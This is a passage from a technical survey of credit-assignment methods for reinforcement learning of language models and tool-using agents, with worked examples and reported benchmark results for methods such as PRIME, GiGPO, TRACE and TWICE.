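| All (GRPO) | 65.3 |
| High-entropy only | 64.8 |
| High-entropy at first, gradually adding the rest | 66.2 |
| End of the answer at first, gradually adding earlier tokens | 67.5 |

The best rule ignored entropy and used only a token's position. The weak result for the fixed mask fits the earlier finding that smaller models gain less, but the two studies also started from different kinds of models. Multiplying advantages by an entropy-based weight instead of masking tokens scored 65.4, and the policy's entropy collapsed quickly (a later section explains why this is a problem).

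### How weights can mislead

An entropy mask has the advantage of giving good and bad choices at a given point the same weight, because the entropy there is the same whichever token the policy draws. Other weights, such as surprisal, depend on the token drawn. Surprisal is −log π(yₜ | sₜ), so it is higher for less probable tokens.

Suppose one token leads to success with probability 0.9 and a rarer one with probability 0.7, while the baseline for the whole prompt is 0.5. Their average credits are +0.4 and +0.2. If the rarer token gets three times the weight, its credit becomes +0.6, and training favors it even though it leads to success less often.

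Token weights can also become uninformative when developers save memory with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that entropy and surprisal then mostly reflect the frozen model, and that training changes token probabilities only slightly. Rescaling these small changes into weights can either hide the differences between tokens or exaggerate them. If the changes are 0.0001 for one token and 0.001 for another, adding a constant of 0.01 to each makes the weights almost equal. Without the constant, a negligible difference gives the second token ten times as much credit as the first.

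Lafuente-Mercado proposes checking for both problems with the effective share of tokens, 1/(T · Σwₜ²), where T is the number of tokens in the answer and the weights wₜ add up to 1. Equal weights give 1, and splitting all the credit equally among ten of 1,000 tokens gives 0.01. Lafuente-Mercado also proposes a replacement that weights each token by how far the add-on shifts the model's internal state at that token. It was competitive with the other weights in a small test on MATH.

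The objection to entropy is less convincing than the one to probability changes. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, 87 percent of the highest-entropy positions were the same before and after training. Entropy therefore mostly reflected the original model in that run too, but the mask still helped.

### Signed credit from two models

Yu and colleagues had a language model judge each step in answers to 500 MATH problems. It rated 51.5 percent of the steps in failed answers as correct and 6.6 percent of the steps in successful answers as wrong. A correct step does not always have a positive advantage, but these figures suggest that giving every step in an answer equal credit often gets the sign wrong.

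One source of signed credit comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. DPO has no separate reward model. It scores an answer by comparing its probability under the trained model π with its probability under a frozen reference model π_ref, usually the model before this training:

r(y) = β · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = Σₜ β · log [π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)]

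Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. The constant β sets the scale of the score, which splits into one term per token.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) proved that each term is an advantage of the best policy for an objective that rewards good answers but penalizes departures from π_ref. They illustrated this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a summary of a post about a job offer. When they changed the salary and the level of the position to wrong values, the altered words stood out in the token scores. The example is qualitative, and they called for larger studies.

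Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that the result does not depend on DPO. Any training that scores finished answers with this ratio also produces a score for each prefix. To see why, split the ratio for a whole answer into a part for the prefix and a part for the rest. If the reference model writes the rest, the second part averages exactly 1, because the trained model's probabilities for all continuations add up to 1. The prefix score is therefore

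q(s) = β · log E[ e^(r/β) ]

where the average is over the reference model's continuations from s. This is an exponential average, which gives extra weight to good outcomes. The table applies it to the three-step example, with the original policy as reference and a reward of 1 or 0. (A trained model's scores would also differ by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the credits.)

| β | Value after A | Value after B | Credit for A | Credit for B |
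|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.30 | +0.24 | −0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.92 | +0.024 | −0.046 |

When β is very large, these are the ordinary values. As β shrinks, the value of every prefix that can still succeed approaches 1, much like *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels. Yuan and colleagues argue that a score between these extremes may be more accurate than either, but their proof shows only that the score lies between them.

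In practice, they used β = 0.05 and trained only on whether answers were right or wrong. Their scorer was better at best-of-N selection than their own version of *Math-Shepherd*, whose labels took 38.8 times as much computation to obtain. Adding step labels did not improve the scorer further. When the reference model already had strong training, leaving it out of the score reduced accuracy little or not at all, so the theory may not fully explain why the scorer works.

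### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used this ratio as a reward for training. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one model: the policy, the reward model π_φ and the frozen reference. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and a program checks them.
2. The procedure drops prompts that are too easy or too hard.
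3. Each token gets the reward β · log [π_φ(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)].
4. The reward model trains on the checked answers, learning to score correct ones higher.
5. The policy trains on two sums added together: the token rewards from that point to the end, and the outcome reward, each with a leave-one-out baseline.

At first, the reward model and the reference model are identical, so every token reward is zero and PRIME is the same as RLOO. The reward model then learns from new answers in every round, using checks that training has already made, so it is much easier to keep up to date than a PRM that needs step labels.

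A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 240 steps with PRIME averaged 41.0 percent on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9 percent when trained with outcome rewards alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40 percent as many steps. Each step took 28 percent longer, so the total time was about half.

The researchers also trained a reward model in advance on 500,000 extra answers and froze it. It was initially accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones but got worse as the policy changed, whereas reward models that kept training improved.

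Another experiment casts doubt on whether token credit caused the gain. Let v(s) be the sum of the token rewards up to prefix s. One version of the method used v as a baseline, and another added up the token rewards from token t onward:

- Baseline: R − v(sₜ)
- Reward: R + v(end) − v(sₜ)

The second version did much better, but the two differ only by v(end), the reward model's score for the finished answer, which is the same for every token. The extra gain must therefore come from adding a second outcome score, which can rank answers that the checker treats as equal, and not from telling tokens apart.

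*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same ratio to an agent's whole steps and learns it from pairs of attempts. It describes PRIME as limited to right-or-wrong outcomes, although Cui and colleagues used PRIME with programs scored by the share of tests they passed.

### A stronger model as teacher

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for the final stage of its V4 model, takes credit from a stronger model. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes its own probability for every token the student chose. In one common version, the credit is

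log P_teacher(yₜ | sₜ) − log P_student(yₜ | sₜ)

Suppose the teacher would pick method A 90 percent of the time and then calculate correctly 95 percent of the time. The failed rollout through A gets:

| Step | Exact advantage | Credit from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Picks method A | +0.3 | log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 |
| Miscalculates | −0.8 | log(0.05/0.2) = −1.39 |
| Copies out the result | 0 | 0 |

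All the signs are correct without anyone having to check the answer. But because the student learns to match the teacher, it also learns the teacher's mistakes. This credit also ignores what a token leads to, so if the teacher often chooses a route that only a stronger model can finish, the student learns to take that route too.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that on-policy distillation can match or beat reinforcement learning with answer checks. The drawbacks of distillation are the compute needed to run a larger teacher and the need for the teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

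### Credit from hindsight

In principle, the policy's own successes can take the teacher's place. A choice that is more common in successful rollouts than in rollouts generally has probably helped. Bayes' rule makes this exact when the reward is 1 or 0:

P(yₜ | sₜ, success) / π(yₜ | sₜ) = P(success | sₜ, yₜ) / P(success | sₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) / V(sₜ)

The left side is the probability of a choice given success, divided by its ordinary probability. The right side is the expected reward after the choice, divided by the value before it. Subtracting 1 from this ratio and multiplying by V(sₜ) gives the advantage. In the three-step example, 80 percent of the successful rollouts picked A, although the policy picks it half the time.

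| Choice | Ordinary probability | Probability given success | Ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.3 |
| Method B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3 |
| Right calculation after A | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 × 0.25 = +0.2 |
| Wrong calculation after A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 |

The ratio also explains the last row of the earlier table for β, where β = 0.05 and the credit for A was 0.05 · log 1.6 = 0.024. For small β and a reward of 1 or 0, the token scores in DPO and PRIME would ideally be hindsight ratios on a logarithmic scale.

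The probability of a token given success is unknown. Self-distillation tries to approximate it by showing the same model the correct answer and measuring the probability it then assigns to each token it wrote.

### Showing the model the answer

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a method of this kind called SDPO. The student sees only the question x and writes an answer. The teacher is the same model with extra information y* in its prompt, such as a verified solution. As *DemoPSD* (2026) writes out the objective, training minimizes

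Σₜ KL( π(· | x, sₜ) ‖ π(· | x, y*, sₜ) )

where KL measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are, and sₜ here stands for the answer so far. The gradient changes only the student's side. Otherwise, training could close the gap by teaching the model to ignore y*.

The extra information can also be a comment on the student's attempt. In the version of SDPO tested in *MulFeRL* (2026), GPT-4o writes the feedback, and the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student with that feedback in its prompt. The teacher scores the tokens the student has already written, so SDPO needs no new rollout and no separate reward model.

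A reference answer is a poor substitute for the event of success, partly because it is one particular text. Yang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's measures how much that token raises the probability of the reference. Suppose a model normally picks methods A and B equally often, but picks B 90 percent of the time after seeing a reference solution that uses B. The ratio is then 1.8 for B and 0.2 for A, while the true hindsight ratios, which condition on success, are 0.4 for B and 1.6 for A.

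Second, a model does not update its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it reads new information in its prompt. After seeing that the answer is 12, it may write 12 immediately or refer to the solution it has seen. Neither behavior helps a student that has to solve the problem without seeing the answer.

### Leaked answers

Yang and colleagues observed the second problem in training. One model, which had no reference solution, wrote "the reference solution says 'No'" and reconsidered its own calculation. Such leaks became more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

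The paper traces the leaks to a gap between student and teacher that the student can't close. Suppose half of the reference solutions to similar problems use method A and half use B, and the teacher follows the reference 90 percent of the time. The student can't see the teacher's reference, so its best policy is to choose each method half the time. That still leaves a divergence of 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2 = 0.37 on every problem. The paper proves that this remainder is the mutual information between the next token and the reference, which is how much information the reference gives the teacher about that token.

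The researchers acknowledge that the remainder does not change the average gradient. In their explanation, individual updates still pull toward particular references, and these pulls accumulate instead of canceling. A simpler cause may be that, if each training question has only one reference, the student can reduce its loss by memorizing the reference for each question.

Leaks still occurred when the student copied less from the teacher, although they became rarer when it matched only the probability of its own top token. Matching only the teacher's most probable token made them worse. With a separate, larger teacher that did not see the reference, the divergence fell steadily. The privileged critics in an earlier section also see the reference, but those used only as baselines do not push the policy toward the reference's wording.

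### Letting the outcome set the direction

Yang and colleagues' own method, RLSD, turns the teacher's signal back into a weight. The final outcome decides whether a token gets positive or negative credit, and the ratio of teacher to student probability decides how much:

wₜ = P_teacher / P_student in an answer with a positive advantage, and P_student / P_teacher in one with a negative advantage

The method keeps this weight between 0.8 and 1.2 and averages it with equal credit. The model trained with this method has 8 billion parameters, reads images and text, and was tested on five benchmarks.

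| Method | Extra information for the teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 51.5 |
| GRPO | None | 53.9 |
| Self-distillation on reference solutions | Full solution | 52.5 |
| SDPO | An earlier successful answer | 52.7 |
| GRPO plus self-distillation | Full solution | 52.9 |
| RLSD | Final answer only | 56.2 |

Token credit seems unlikely to explain the whole lead over GRPO. In the reported settings, the weight determined half of each token's credit at the start of training and had no effect after step 50 of 200. Even at the start, it could change a token's credit by at most 10 percent. In the failed rollout through A, an ideal teacher would change GRPO's credit of −0.58 to −0.52 for picking A and to −0.64 for the miscalculation. The comparison with pure self-distillation is also uneven, because the pure self-distillation runs used a learning rate ten times as high.

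Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Experience Twice*, propose a signed version that replaces the reference answer with a rubric. For each task, an agent makes eight attempts. The same model reads them, without their rewards, and writes four sets of criteria, such as checking a product's features before buying it. A frozen model scores every attempt on every criterion. The method keeps the set whose scores correlate best with the actual rewards, adds it to the prompt, and recomputes the probability of each token. The credit is

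Aₜ = A_GRPO + α · [log π(yₜ | rubric, sₜ) − log π(yₜ | sₜ)]

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this method beat the best alternative by 12.1 percentage points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 3.4 points with a 4-billion-parameter model. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it led by 2.8 and 10.9 points, respectively.

The rubric's effect on any one token is small here too. With α = 0.01, a token that the rubric makes 1.6 times as likely gains only 0.005. Reversing a penalty of −0.58 would require the rubric to make the token e⁵⁸ times as likely. Small adjustments in the same direction can add up over 300 updates, and they matter most when GRPO's advantage is zero because all eight attempts earned the same reward. But in that case the correlation used to choose the rubric is undefined, so it provides no evidence about which criteria are useful.

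## Credit for turns when the model uses tools

A model that uses tools writes a message, such as some reasoning followed by a search query, and reads what the environment returns before writing the next one. A turn is one message and the text returned in response. Turn-level credit gives every token in the message the same advantage. The returned text gets no credit because the policy didn't write it, but it becomes part of the prefix for the next turn.

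Tools also add a new source of randomness. In a written answer, each token leads to exactly one new prefix, so its advantage is the change in value. The same search query can return different results, so its advantage is the average change in value over the possible results. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 before a query. Half the time, the query finds a useful page and the chance rises to 0.9. Otherwise, it falls to 0.3. The change in value is +0.4 or −0.2, so the query's advantage is +0.1.

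### Longer, costlier and harder to repeat

Zhang puts typical agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Untrained agents also fail at most long tasks. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* that every rollout failed in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, and in 14 of the first 16 on WebShop, the simulated online store. Each failure can use a lot of computing time. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in a Linux terminal, and one batch of rollouts took hundreds of hours of sandbox time.

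Tool use also makes it harder to return to an earlier point. VinePPO can estimate the value of a half-written proof by having the policy continue from the same text. When the policy uses tools, the training procedure must also restore files, running programs and web pages, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The text may also leave out facts that affect the outcome, such as a background process that is about to crash.

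### When a log can't show whether an action helped

Zhang gives an example in which the text, the action and the reward together can't reveal even the sign of an action's effect. In concrete terms, suppose a server has a hidden setting that is on half the time, while the screen always looks the same. In the log, the agent restarts the server whenever the setting is on, waits whenever it is off, and always succeeds. Two different cases fit this log equally well:

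| Hidden setting | Logged action | Reward | Other action, case 1 | Other action, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restart | 1 | Waiting earns 0 | Waiting earns 1 |
| Off | Wait | 1 | Restarting earns 1 | Restarting earns 0 |

In case 1, restarting is better by 1 when the setting is on and makes no difference when it is off, so its average effect is +0.5. In case 2, restarting makes no difference when the setting is on and is worse by 1 when it is off, so its average effect is −0.5. We couldn't tell which case is true from a longer log of the same kind.

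Restoring the complete state, including its hidden parts, settles the question because the procedure can then try both actions from the same starting point. Without restoration, Zhang requires two assumptions about the log. Among cases with the same recorded state, the agent's choice must be unrelated to how well each action would have worked, and the agent must sometimes choose each action.

Ordinary training usually satisfies the first assumption, which the example breaks. If a policy chooses its message using only the recorded text and fresh random numbers, its choice can't depend on a setting that the text doesn't show. The policy gradient therefore stays correct on average even when part of the environment is hidden. The assumption is more likely to fail with logs from people or other agents, and with methods that compare turns after matching only part of what the agent knew.

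### Comparing actions from the same state

Simulated environments often return to exactly the same state, for instance when several attempts reach the same page of search results. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences in a method called GiGPO:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task from the same starting state, and each attempt gets a group-relative advantage as in GRPO.
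2. The procedure finds environment states that occur more than once, within or across attempts, and collects the actions that the agent took there.
3. Each action gets a return, which is the later reward discounted for every turn it took to arrive.
4. The return minus the average return for that state is the action's step advantage, which the procedure adds to the attempt's advantage.

Suppose one attempt opens the wrong item from a results page, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. Another attempt clicks through to the next page and fails. With a discount of 0.9 per turn and no division by the standard deviation, the three actions on the results page get:

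| Action | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the wrong item | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Opens the right item | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Clicks to the next page | 0 | −0.54 |

GRPO would give the two item choices the same credit. GiGPO ranks them correctly, but only because of the discount, and the wrong choice still gets positive credit. The comparison is also imperfect because the agent had already ruled out one item when it returned to the page, even though the environment was in the same state both times.

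The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs, for the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and benchmark | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 51.5 | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| 7B, WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

Fan and colleagues reran the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and also found gains, from 66.3 to 86.3 percent on ALFWorld and from 59.1 to 66.1 percent on WebShop. GiGPO's extra computation takes about half a second of a six-minute update.

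Both benchmarks are small simulated environments that suit GiGPO, which differs from GRPO only when states recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65 percent of states recurred during training. Even when states recur, GiGPO adds nothing if every attempt fails, because all the returns are then zero.

### One critic prediction per turn

A critic can estimate the value of a state that occurs only once. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a critic that makes one prediction per turn, after the latest tool result and before the model's next message. They apply generalized advantage estimation over turns instead of tokens and assign the resulting advantage to every token in the message. They argue that estimating value at each token is harder, because the prefix sometimes grows by one token and sometimes by a whole web page.

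Counting in turns also makes values of λ below 1 practical. Li and colleagues used λ = 0.9 and a discount of 0.99 per turn, so the final reward has 35 percent of its weight at the first of ten turns. If the same settings applied to each of several thousand tokens, the reward would have almost no weight at the first token. Li and colleagues conclude that token-level PPO needs both settings at 1, although *VAPO* and later methods made λ work below 1 by adjusting it to the answer's length.

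PPO can also use rewards that the environment gives along the way. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) adds each turn's reward to the one-step error at the last token of that turn, and the advantage estimate carries the reward back to earlier tokens.

Li and colleagues tested Turn-PPO on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes around a small grid. The table shows average rewards, which are on a different scale in each environment.

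| Environment and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO's lead over token-level PPO is small on WebShop and larger on Sokoban. Better credit assignment may not explain the whole lead, because Turn-PPO also limits updates per message instead of per token. In the WebShop runs with reasoning, removing GRPO's standard-deviation normalization or its penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent the crash, and training on more varied problems only delayed it.

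In Feng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GRPO trained without crashing and, with the smaller model, clearly beat PPO. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues found that the critic needs a learning rate five to ten times the policy's, while Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every method.

### Why T1 uses PPO

T1 is a much larger experiment in a more realistic environment. Its model has 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for each token, and can make 300 or more tool calls per task in a real Linux shell. The reward, given only at the end, is the number of tests the finished work passes divided by 20. A separate critic as large as the policy predicts this reward at every token.

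Before choosing PPO, Yang and colleagues tried GRPO with the same tasks, reward and hardware budget. The training reward fluctuated without a trend, and the model solved 51.7 percent of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 at both step 10 and step 20, the only checkpoints they scored. With PPO, its score rose from 49.4 percent before reinforcement learning to 56.2 percent at step 10 and 64.0 percent at step 110.

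The researchers prefer PPO on long tasks partly because methods that sample a group of rollouts for each task get no signal from many groups on hard tasks and have to wait for the slowest rollout in each group. These methods also fit fewer different tasks into a batch of the same size, whereas PPO's batch of 512 rollouts covered 512 tasks.

These reasons are plausible, but the comparison is short. The gap at step 10 was four tasks, and repeated tests of one checkpoint can differ by about three. PPO stayed between 55 and 57 percent from step 20 to step 60, and its later gains, at steps 70 and 110, came long after the last GRPO score. PPO also started with a critic already trained for one full pass over another set of 14,601 tasks. The batch size may also have favored PPO, since Wei and colleagues found its largest lead on terminal tasks at 512 rollouts and almost none at 2,048.

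T1 also provides only weak evidence that finer credit assignment helps. It uses λ = 1, so the critic serves only as a baseline and a sound command is still penalized for a later mistake. In preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, faster critic training improved the critic's predictions but did not increase the policy's reward.

### Rewarding progress toward a known answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, replace the critic with a frozen copy of the original policy. After each tool result, this copy computes the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, given everything in the rollout so far. If this average is ℓₖ after turn k, the remaining gap is

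dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1

and the credit for the next turn is

log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A turn that halves the gap gets a credit of log 2 ≈ 0.69, and one that leaves it unchanged gets 0. The credits add up to log(d₀ / d_T), where d₀ is the starting gap and d_T is the gap after the last turn, so extra searches that find nothing can't raise the total.

A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer becomes more probable when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages each turn's credit with the credits of the next two turns, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. For a rollout with a starting gap of 4:

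| Turn | Gap afterward | One-turn credit | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and gets links | 4 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Opens a useful page | 2 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Repeats the old search | 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Finds the key passage | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The look-ahead rewards the first search, as intended, but it gives even more credit to the pointless repeat. The total rises from 1.39 to 1.69, so the protection against padding is no longer exact. TRACE adds part of the GRPO advantage to turns near the end, multiplies the turn credit by 0.2, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

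The researchers trained on synthetic questions that require several documents from a fixed collection. They tested on BrowseComp-Plus, which also uses a fixed collection, and on three benchmarks with live web search.

| Model | Method | BrowseComp-Plus | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | GRPO | 36.4 | 32.5 |
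| Qwen3-30B | GiGPO | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | TRACE | 42.6 | 38.1 |

TRACE beat GRPO on every benchmark with both models, while GiGPO fell below GRPO on average, perhaps because identical states are rarer in open-ended search. With the smaller model, using the longest look-ahead tested in the turn reward lowered BrowseComp-Plus accuracy to 28.9 percent, below plain GRPO. Each ablation was a single training run. Tao and colleagues also warn that the method suits short, known answers, since the probability of one reference patch may be a poor measure of progress on a programming task.

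Fan and colleagues asked a general-purpose model whether each turn made progress, which requires no reference answer. Adding its scores to GRPO raised success from 66.3 to 90.0 percent on ALFWorld and from 59.1 to 72.2 percent on WebShop. On WebShop, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so buying got low scores and searching got high ones. Using these scores directly would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. The researchers therefore compared each action's score only with the scores of other actions of the same kind.

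### Changing the choice but keeping the luck

Rerunning a rollout with a different action directly measures the action's effect, but the two outcomes can also differ by chance. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise with a method called TWICE. A program can sample a token by adding a random number to each candidate's log-probability and picking the highest total. TWICE ties these random numbers to the turn, line and position in the text. It then samples a different message for one turn and finishes the rollout using the original random numbers for later turns. The turn's credit is the original outcome minus the new one.

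Suppose one query leads to a correct answer 55 percent of the time and another 45 percent of the time. The table compares fresh random numbers with perfectly matched ones.

| Later random numbers | Only the better query succeeds | Only the worse query succeeds | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Perfectly matched | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The average difference between the two queries is 0.1 with or without matching, but when both have the same luck, the worse query never scores higher. Although matches are imperfect in practice, the share of credits with the wrong sign fell from 21.7 to 6.9 percent in the experiments.

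On seven question-answering benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 37.4 percent with GRPO to 42.7 percent with TWICE for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0 to 46.5 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model. TWICE generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but doubling GRPO's tokens raised its accuracy by only 0.7 points. CRR, a similar method that uses fresh random numbers, reached 40.3 and 44.3 percent with as many tokens as TWICE, so matching the random numbers seems to account for more than 2 points of the gain. The agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia at most four times per question. Live tools can return different results on each run, which would bring back some of the randomness that TWICE removes.

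Other methods save computation by measuring fewer turns. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) have a language model compare successful and failed rollouts and pick a segment that may have made the difference. They restore the environment before and after that segment and sample new endings from both points. If the success rate is higher after the segment, they add the difference to the segment's credit. This improved average scores over GRPO by a relative 9.9 percent with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1 percent with a 4-billion-parameter one. These results come from ALFWorld, WebShop and search over a fixed collection, where restoring the state is relatively easy.

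Keeping only positive differences also rewards some segments by chance. If the true success rate is one half at both points and four endings are sampled from each, a useless segment would get a bonus 36 percent of the time.

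## Which answers are sampled and kept

A training procedure can learn only from answers that the policy happens to write. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.02 of answering a problem correctly, eight independently sampled answers include a correct one about 15 percent of the time, while 64 include one 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73 percent of the time. When every answer in the group is wrong, no rule for assigning credit can favor a correct answer over a wrong one. The probability that at least one of k answers is correct is called pass@k. Averaged over a test set, it also measures the share of problems a model can be expected to solve within k tries.

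### Splitting the budget

The number of answers in a training run is the number of problems per update, times the answers per problem, times the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, about a million answers are enough for 4,096 updates with eight answers per problem, or 64 updates with 512 answers per problem.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared such splits in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. The model initially solved the easy problems in 30 to 60 percent of attempts and the hard ones at most once in 16 attempts.

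Small groups brought quick gains that soon leveled off, so the best group size grew with the budget, up to a limit. On the easy set, the limit was about 512 answers per problem, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On the hard set, it was lower, and groups of 512 reduced final accuracy. The researchers suggest that large groups use most of their answers on problems the model still never solves, while smaller groups leave more updates for problems it can learn to solve.

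The best group size also depends on the goal. On the easy set, getting all four answers right called for larger groups than getting at least one right. On the hard set, getting at least one right called for the larger groups, because they mainly helped the model find rare successes. The number of problems per update mattered less than group size. Varying it changed the final reward by 1.9 percent on the easy set and 2.2 percent on the hard set, while varying the group size changed it by 9.2 and 3.1 percent.

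If every problem had its own parameters, in theory it would be better to make more updates than to sample larger groups of answers per problem. In practice, problems share the model's parameters, so learning one can undo progress on another. With the same total number of answers, groups of eight left some of the easy problems almost unsolvable, while groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly.

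These limits depend on the training setup. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best group size stopped growing at 256 because the model began to overfit. Only training on the easy set included an entropy bonus and a penalty for drifting from the original model, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference between the two sets.

### Dropping problems that are always solved or always failed

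*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling to replace the groups that give GRPO no signal. The procedure samples 16 answers to each prompt from the policy, discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues with new prompts until the batch has 512 usable groups. If 44 percent of groups give no signal, as Bay and Yearick found for groups of eight on Big-Math, the policy has to generate about 1.8 times as many answers per update.

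The ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers added dynamic sampling last, after four other changes to GRPO, and it raised their 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50 percent. The extra sampling barely lengthened training, because the longest answers determine how long each round takes and because the model needed fewer updates.

The discarded groups would have added nothing to the update, so replacing them has much the same effect as using a larger batch. This also answers part of a criticism in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), that the filter steers training toward problems of medium difficulty. Training favors those problems because every problem gets the same number of answers, which *Reinforce-Ada* remedies by sampling more answers for harder problems.

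Dynamic sampling doesn't always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it required more compute and held back accuracy after about step 75. The paper suggests that the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only worse ones to compare, but *DAPO*'s rule drops all of a prompt's answers together, so something else must be the cause.

### Learning from successes, failures or both

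The simplest way to use a checker is to keep the correct answers and train the model to imitate them. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT++, an improved version of this method, with methods that also learn from incorrect answers. For each update, they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

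| Method | Answers used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ | Correct only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | All | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | All, but groups without signal count for nothing | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Groups with both right and wrong answers | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations and then slowed as its answers became less varied. It also needs correct answers to imitate, and *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that hard prompts take many samples to produce one. If each sample has a 2% chance of being correct, it takes 50 samples on average.

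Xiong and colleagues attribute plain REINFORCE's weaker results to groups in which every answer is wrong. With rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline, such a group pushes the policy away from all four answers without favoring any alternative. Dropping these groups produced most of the improvement with Llama, while dropping all-correct groups did little. But subtracting the group mean also gives an all-wrong group zero credit, and subtracting the mean alone did not improve the reward, so the explanation is incomplete.

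In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) also ran the opposite experiment, updating the policy only on wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight sampled answers per problem, then sampled 256 answers to each test problem.

| Training on MATH | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
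| Successes only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| Both, successes weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

Although failure-only training never rewarded a correct answer, it nearly matched GRPO on a single try and did not lower the model's score at 256 tries. Success-only training lowered that score by 5.7 points.

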